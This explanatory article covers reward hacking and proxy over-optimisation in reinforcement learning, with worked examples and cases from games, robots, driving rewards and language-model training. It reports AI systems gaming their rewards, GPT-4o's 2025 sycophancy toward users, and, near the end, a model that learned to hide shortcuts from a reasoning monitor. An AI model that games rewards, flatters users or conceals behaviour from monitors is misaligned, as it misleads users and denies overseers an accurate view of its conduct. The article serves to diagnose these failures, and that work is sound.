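# When the summed reward rises and the intended outcome does not: detecting proxy over-optimisation in reinforcement learning

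## Rewards built from several parts, and how their sum can hide a decline

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, the rule the system uses to choose its actions is the policy, and one complete attempt is a rollout. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. Its policy decides whether to turn the heater on or off at a given room temperature, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random, but after many rollouts it turns it on when the room is cold. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is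 usually one prompt and the model's answer.

Engineers track training with a curve that plots the average reward of each batch of rollouts against the number of training steps. A rising curve means the policy is getting better at earning the reward, but not necessarily at what the engineers intended. When the reward is a sum of several scores, the curve can rise while the most important score falls.

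A reward can also be a single score, which for a mathematics problem might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But a weak model may get nearly every attempt wrong, and if every rollout in a batch scores 0, there is no difference between them to learn from. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, lists a reward stuck at zero as a separate symptom and points the reader to partial credit. Designers therefore add smaller rewards that a weak model can earn early, such as one for putting the answer in the right place. They also add rewards because they want answers to be readable, free of harmful content and reasonably short to save computing time, and a check on the final answer measures none of these qualities.

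The number of components varies. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with two, accuracy and format, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The reward in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), for a system that recognises emotions, has six. Accuracy has a weight of 4.0 out of 10.0, and the rest is split among valid formatting, comparative reasoning, references to hypotheses, consistent evidence and agreement with annotated cues. For school arithmetic, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 points for a correct answer. It also gives 0.5 each for complete tags, the presence of a number and the expected structure, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. A well-formatted wrong answer can therefore earn 1.7 of the 3.7 available points. In the same paper's programming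 tasks, code that passes every test earns 1.0, and the other components together can add 2.1.

### The sum and what it stands for

In all these systems the training reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward component, such as correctness or format, and each w is the weight the designer gave it. R is the summed reward, which training raises. A rollout's reward profile is the list of its component scores before they are summed. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way.

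The intended outcome is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not any component of the reward measures it. A proxy is a measurable score used in its place. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward. An answer checker has such a gap if the designers also care about the reasoning, because a lucky guess with made-up working scores the same as a proper derivation.

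Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the intended outcome. Lambert describes a typical case in which the training reward keeps rising while quality, measured separately, peaks and then declines. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy doesn't fully match the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is based on an observation the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975 and is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

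### How a gain covers a loss

Since R is a weighted sum, any change in it is a weighted sum of the changes in the components:

ΔR = w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + … + wₙΔrₙ

The same equation holds for batch averages, which the training curve plots. If r₁ is correctness and it falls, R still rises if the other terms together gain more than w₁ times the drop. In the school-arithmetic reward above, correctness is worth 2.0 and a format check is worth 0.5, so a format check that goes from never passing to always passing offsets a drop of 25 percentage points in correctness. All five small components together could offset a drop of 85 points.

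Once the easy components reach their maximum, they add nothing more to ΔR, and any further fall in correctness lowers the total. The sum can therefore hide the largest decline in correctness early in training, when the easy components still have most of their range left.

In an invented example, a model learns to solve word problems, and its reward is the weighted sum of three scores from 0 to 1: correctness (weight 1.0), format (0.5) and brevity (0.5). The engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every hundred steps.

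| Training step (invented data) | Correctness (weight 1.0) | Format (0.5) | Brevity (0.5) | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

The total rises at every checkpoint, by a little less each time, as it would in a healthy run nearing its maximum. Correctness peaks at step 100 and then falls to well below where it started. Between steps 100 and 300, this fall lowers the sum by 0.18, but format adds 0.20 and brevity 0.23, so the sum still rises by 0.25. Choosing a checkpoint by the summed reward would select the last one, which is the worst of the four at solving problems. Yuan and colleagues recorded a more abrupt change in a real run, where the sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five training steps while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

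If the designer had weighted correctness at 3.0, the same component scores would have given totals of 1.55, 1.93, 1.94 and 1.82, and the decline would have been visible by the end. But training with that weight would have given the model different updates, so the component scores would also have been different.

### Three runs with the same curve

Two other invented runs with the same weights produce exactly the same four totals as the run in the table.

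| Step (invented data) | Summed reward, all three runs | Correctness in the run above | Correctness in a run with unsound working | Sound working in that run (unrewarded) | Correctness in a slow run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In the run above, correctness is both the intended outcome and one of the reward components, and it falls. The training data already contain the evidence, so recording correctness separately would be enough to reveal the decline.

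In the run with unsound working, every component improves. Correctness rises from 0.40 to 0.58, format from 0.30 to 0.74 and brevity from 0.40 to 0.62. But if the designers wanted a tutor whose working a pupil could rely on, the outcome gets worse. The share of answers with sound working drops from 0.35 to 0.24, and no component measures it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a standing weakness of rewards that check only final answers, since such a reward is equally high for a faithful derivation and for a guess with fabricated steps. Examining the components separately does not reveal the decline, because they all rise. Only a held-out evaluation, which measures the outcome and is never used as a training reward, would show it.

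No score declines in the slow run. Format reaches 1.00 and brevity 0.72 by step 300, while correctness stays around 0.40. The model may have learned the easy things first, and more training may or may not raise correctness. Telling a flat score from a falling one requires enough test problems. With 256 problems and a success rate near 40%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single drop from 0.40 to 0.38 is weak evidence of a decline, while the fall from 0.46 to 0.28 is far too large to be chance.

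The same ambiguity affects comparisons between training methods. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one, using a reward that combines accuracy, format and length with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. Over seven repetitions, the new method had a higher summed reward averaged over training (1.130 against 1.089) but slightly lower accuracy on problems kept out of training (0.438 against 0.446). Repetitions of the same method varied by about 0.01, so the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with a loss, but they give no evidence that the higher summed reward came with better accuracy.

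### From the sum to the update

The training algorithm updates the policy using each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the policy. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once that ratio has moved in the favoured direction beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This method, called clipping, scored an average of 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With neither clipping nor any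 other penalty, the average was −0.39. PPO generally also trains a second network to predict future reward and uses its predictions as a baseline. For a language model, this second network is usually about as large as the model itself.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, does without the second network. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline. The DeepSeek-AI team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the advantage of answer i as

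Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers have summed rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four have the same total, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the reward has several components, the usual practice is to add them up and apply this formula to the totals.

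Clipping restrains a single update, but hundreds of small updates can still carry a policy a long way from where it began. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far. It compares the probabilities that the trained model P and the starting model Q assign to each possible output x:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is 0 when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the trained model often writes things that the starting model almost never wrote. If the starting model gives a short answer 10% of the time and a long one 90% of the time, and training reverses those proportions, the divergence from that choice alone is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. It would be 1.76 whether the short answers were right or wrong, so it can't be used to tell whether the change was an improvement.

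Designers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from what training maximises, to keep the model near its starting point. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), while GRPO includes it as a separate term in the training objective. The DeepSeek-AI team note that PPO's approach may implicitly penalise long answers, because the penalties add up with each token. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty.

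### Where the fault may lie

Researchers disagree about why the summed reward can rise while the intended outcome falls. One view is that each component is an imperfect proxy that stops helping once training has pushed it far enough. Yuan and colleagues argue that the addition itself causes the problem, since very different reward profiles can have the same total even when every component is sound. A third view is that the training algorithm changes the weights the designer chose. To address this, *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately instead of normalising the sum. Verma objects to one effect of plain addition, which is that failed attempts earn reward for good behaviour, and proposes a gated reward, in which the secondary components count only when correctness is high enough.

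## Cases from games, simulated bodies and robots

Engineers who trained game-playing programs and robots met this problem decades before anyone applied reinforcement learning to reasoning models. The famous cases circulate in conflicting versions. A case is useful as evidence if the original account states the reward terms and the intended outcome clearly and shows how the two diverged. Only some of the famous cases meet all of these conditions.

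The cases are also dated. The bicycle example below is from 1998 and the newest experiment is from 2022, and the agents were small networks that learned a single task from scratch. Their failure rates don't show how often a present-day language model would fail. The underlying problem still applies, because a reward function ranks behaviours in the same order whatever the learner. If a useless behaviour ranks highest, a better learner is more likely to find it.

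### A bicycle, a soccer player, a boat and a brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to stay upright and ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. To speed up learning, they also rewarded the agent whenever it got closer to the goal, a technique called shaping, in addition to the reward for the task. Riding away from the goal was not penalised, so the agent learned to ride in circles.

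Suppose the agent received one point for each metre it moved closer to a distant goal (an invented rate). Riding in a circle 40 metres across brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it 40 metres away on the other half, so each lap adds about 40 points. After 25 laps the agent has as many points as it would get for riding the whole kilometre to the goal, and it can keep circling. Subtracting a point for each metre it moved away would bring each lap's total to zero. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward without changing which policy is best. Neither the summed reward nor a separate log of the progress reward would have revealed the failure, but the distance left at the end of each ride would have.

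Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the circling to a different component. In that version, the agent gets extra reward for balancing, which accumulates until it outweighs the reward for arriving, so the agent circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Both versions have several reward components, but an engineer who relied on the slides would look for the fault in the wrong one.

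Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, cite a soccer agent with a similar flaw. Its designers rewarded it for scoring goals and for touching the ball, and it learned to touch the ball repeatedly. The reward had only two components, so separate counts of goals and touches would have been enough to show what had happened. The paper gives no weights, goal counts or training curves for this example, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for anything more.

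*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained with a single reward component on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

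DeepMind (2020) later described this as a case of shaping, in which the agent received an extra reward for hitting blocks along the track. According to OpenAI, the reward was just the game's score, with nothing added. This changes the remedy, because logging a single reward component would only have duplicated the training curve. OpenAI had also included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score reflected finishing the race, so it used the same measure for training and testing. A count of completed races would have shown the problem.

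Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so the team also rewarded earlier stages. The reward per time step was 0.125 when the fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 when the arm held it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the stack was finished. The fullest version added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as that brick neared the second.

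While designing these components, the team calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick to collect it. The paper mentions this in part of a sentence and shows it in a video, but gives no curve. The same sentence reports that the arm also learned a grip that was no use for stacking, and that it sometimes held on to the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Only the flipping came from a measurement error. When the arm used a bad grip, it had still grasped the brick, so the grasping reward was correct.

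Here the total reward would have been informative to anyone who knew its scale. An attempt lasts 150 steps, so an arm that collected the grasping reward throughout would score 37.5. With the smooth rewards, holding a brick scores at most 0.5 a step, or 75 over the attempt. Policies that reliably stack the bricks score more than 100. A curve that levels off at 35 can look like a finished run, and learning did stop at grasping in one of the team's set-ups, which had rewards for reaching and grasping but no smooth rewards. The direct check is the share of attempts that end in a stack. The team's final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

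*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) built this kind of check into its test environments. Each specification problem has a visible reward and a separate performance function that measures what the designers wanted. After some tuning, two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible reward but poorly on the performance function.

### Nine flawed rewards and larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately produced proxy over-optimisation and measured it. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on each. They then scored the agents with a held-out "true reward".

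In the traffic task, the agent controls the acceleration of self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules on a five-stage scale for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

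Pan and colleagues sort flaws in proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right components but the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological flaw measures a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a flaw of scope measures only part of the area or period that matters.

| Task | Flaw in the training reward | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden fall? |
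|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
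| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some network size while the training reward jumped. They call these sudden changes phase transitions.

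The clearest case involved a highway ramp, where networks controlling a merging car were rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic and slowed the other drivers slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and one merging car at 20, for an average of 24.8. If the merging car stops and the other 20 speed up to 28, the average rises to 26.7. The average commuting time also rises, because the people in the stopped car never get to work.

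In the COVID task, the larger agents tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This improved both outcomes in the training reward by keeping hospital use and average restrictions low. But it also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which the true reward counted as a political cost.

Whether the glucose result is a failure depends on whose goals are used to judge it. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar and used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient short of money and counted $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, though a patient who cared only about health would have preferred it.

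The Riverraid agents show that a flawed reward can be harmless. When the reward penalised shooting, larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and gained points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

Pan and colleagues made agents more capable through longer training as well as larger networks. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward at first rose with the training reward, then fell. This experiment is the closest to over-optimisation within a single run, and it means the table's "no" for that reward needs qualifying. The sudden falls in the table are differences between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they don't show that a training curve would drop as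 abruptly.

In two other experiments, the true reward fell while the training reward hardly changed, so someone watching only for a suspicious rise in the summed reward would have missed both cases. Traffic agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same training reward but a lower true reward. The same happened, more weakly, when COVID agents received more test results from the population.

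A log of each reward component could have exposed only some of these failures. When the penalty for lane changes was too small, a count of lane changes would have shown the problem, but the log would have had no entry for political cost or commuting time when the reward left them out.

To check whether these proxies were simply bad ones, Pan and colleagues ran each of the policies they examined 30 times and correlated the training reward with the true reward across those runs. They did this once very early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The correlation was usually positive at both points, though lower at the later one, and true reward fell even where the correlation was positive. Of the four settings tested, only the one that used average speed on the ramp had a negative correlation. Two scores can therefore rise and fall together across one agent's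 attempts and still diverge when a different agent pursues one of them.

### Detecting a bad agent from its actions

In practice the true reward may be unavailable or seldom measured. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could pick out bad agents without it, in a benchmark they named Polynomaly. The detector compares each unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, calculates the difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. The alarm score is the mean or the range of these differences.

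Each result below is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad policy above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of distance between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw | Policies (bad ones) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
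| Ramp, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, speed for commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing lanes, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The detector that did worse than guessing on the COVID task was among the best on the task where the lanes narrowed, and an engineer could not tell from the results which one to use in advance. The samples are also small. The first row compares seven bad policies with three good ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0% means 17 pairs in the right order. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies caught. On the first task all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score a detector would get by raising the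 alarm on every policy.

The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because one of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and removed the ambiguous ones. A more serious problem is that these detectors, like KL divergence, measure how much one policy differs from another, but not whether the difference is an improvement.

### What published driving rewards pay for a crash

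Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards on purpose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that other researchers had published in earnest. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, filling gaps in the descriptions by writing to the researchers. One reward, from the team behind the CARLA driving simulator, is a typical weighted sum:

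r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres and Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. The damage term for wrecking the car subtracts only as much reward as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress adds. The crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route, and that loss provides nearly all of the deterrent.

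Knox and colleagues compared three scenarios under each of ten rewards. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the parked car above the crash. The researchers could estimate all three totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows five of the nine.

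| Driving task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA | Up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

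The same 10-point collision penalty has very different effects in the two settings. At the roundabout, the car earns nearly 5 points every tenth of a second at its best speed, so the penalty cancels only about 0.2 seconds of driving. At the intersection, the penalty is heavy because a whole successful trip earns only 0.8 points. Judging a weight therefore requires knowing how much the other components contribute over a complete attempt.

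The last two rewards in the table rank the three drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would accept before parking became the better choice. If p is the probability of a safe trip, driving and parking have equal value when

G(parked) = p × G(safe) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a drive. For the intersection this gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five safe trips for every crash. Each safe trip covers roughly 20 metres and the trip with the crash covers half that, so the threshold is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Any policy that crashes less often than that earns more, on average, than a car that never moves.

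For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.962, or about 25 safe trips of 40 metres for every crash, which puts the threshold at one crash every 1.02 kilometres. The appendix prints the crash total as −515.71, but the formula beside it gives −2,342, and only that figure produces the published result. LeTS-Drive's reward was the most cautious of the nine, yet the team roughly estimates that driving would still have a higher expected reward than parking at a crash rate 2,000 times that of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

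For these numbers, Knox and colleagues usually assumed a 1-kilometre route where a paper didn't give the length. They also added up rewards at full value, although nearly all the papers discounted future rewards in training. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away is worth only 37% of its full value, so the trained agents were not maximising exactly these totals. The team also did not measure how often the agents crashed. Still, the gap between 1 kilometre and human driving is far too wide for a different route length to close.

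A beginner crashes constantly, and if every crash is heavily penalised, it may learn never to move and so never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they object to building a lenient penalty into the definition of the task, because that penalty deters crashes less than it should as the agent gets better. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty during training from a low value to its proper one.

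The team's eight sanity checks include comparing drives, calculating the acceptable crash rate and looking for reward shaping. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for overtaking, staying in the middle of the lane and steering straight. A shaping penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

This distinction affects how to read a log of reward components. If fuel cost and collisions are both real outcomes with the right weights, a rise in fuel cost that prevents collisions is an improvement, so a decline in one component need not be a fault. A gain in lane-centring is not necessarily an improvement, because lane-centring is only a hint about how to drive well, and an agent may achieve it by driving worse overall. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping separated the hints from the rewards for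 real outcomes, and only three reported the total reward their agents earned. Without that total, a reader who sees frequent collisions can't tell whether the agent failed to maximise the reward or succeeded.

The remaining checks cover whether trained agents exploit loopholes in the reward, whether the reward omits outcomes such as passenger comfort, and whether it counts any outcome twice. For example, a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both penalise the same damage. The last two checks concern the design process and how fully a paper describes it.

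All eight research groups that explained their process to Knox and colleagues had chosen a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Eureka, a later system, uses a language model to make such adjustments. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually adjust the reward on short runs and then train the final agent for longer. The Riverraid experiment shows that a reward can look sound throughout a short run and pass its proxy point only in a longer one. Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully described its reward, discounting, stopping conditions and time steps. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers in autonomous driving gave too little attention to reward design.

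## Cases from the training of language models

Language models are often trained partly on scores that, unlike the rewards in the driving cases, an engineer could not write down as a formula. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer people or another language model preferred, and train a network called a reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores new answers as the language model is trained. It can cover qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which are hard to check by rule, but it also learns to reward anything else that the preferred answers had in common.

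Answer length is a well-known example from the early years of the method. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models on three sets of preference data and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. This shows that a reward model's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. It doesn't show that readers were better served, because a language model judged the improvement, and such models may also rate long answers more highly.

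### The helpfulness reward in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards alone, because it had found that a policy can learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training. But R1, the version for general use, also had to handle requests with no single correct answer. Its final stage of reinforcement learning therefore kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic problems, and used reward models to score other answers for helpfulness and safety.

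To train the helpfulness model, the team used 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The team averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They kept preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset to reduce the length bias that Singhal and colleagues described.

The helpfulness reward still went wrong. A plot in the paper's supplement shows it trending upwards during training while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. The accompanying text doesn't quantify either change, so the plot is better evidence that the two diverged than of how far they did.

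The team attribute the fall to flaws in the reward model, which gave high scores to answers that people would not have preferred. But the two curves measure different kinds of work, so training on general requests could instead have eroded the model's skill at contest programming, even if the reward model had scored helpfulness perfectly. Human ratings of the general answers at each checkpoint would help to separate these explanations. Ratings that fell as the reward rose would show that the reward model was flawed, while rising ratings would show that training for helpfulness was reducing programming skill.

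DeepSeek's remedy was to use preference rewards, along with general requests, only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The finished model improved by 25% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17% on Arena-Hard, two tests of how well users would like its answers, and made small gains in mathematics and programming. The Arena-Hard result is less independent because the team had used that test's prompt format to collect the judgments for the helpfulness model.

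The same training also rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had often mixed languages in its reasoning. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. The team accepted this loss and kept the reward because people prefer text they can read. In both this case and the helpfulness case, a component rose and coding got worse, but only the latter was a failure by the team's own standards.

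### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

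The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on many reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to how the model used recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

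A new component can do this even if nobody lowers the weight of the old one. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the designers add user feedback to the primary reward with a weight of 0.6, the honest answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14, so training now favours flattery.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no weights or reward curves, and it describes no training run that left out the feedback signal and kept the other changes. The signal probably contributed, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but readers can't tell from the account how much of the shift it caused. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

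Most of the checks before the launch looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. No evaluation used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the approval process.

The company also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Those who received the new model seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, its ratings in the tests would have improved too. The A/B tests were therefore only partly a held-out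 evaluation. OpenAI's boat-racing benchmark had a similar problem, because it used the same score as the training reward.

OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time with each new version before launch, and some of those who tried this update warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results, and they launched the update. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its approval process and to treat behavioural problems as possible grounds for stopping a launch.

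### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would look like success to anyone tracking the penalty. But features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of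 shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The penalty now depended more on how openly the model discussed shortcuts than on how often it took them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google says its policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that look for such behaviour (quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*).

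### An experiment with a planted reward

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at double-digit rates. Rates for finished models don't show how cheating develops during training. To study that, researchers need a flaw they can track from the first training step.

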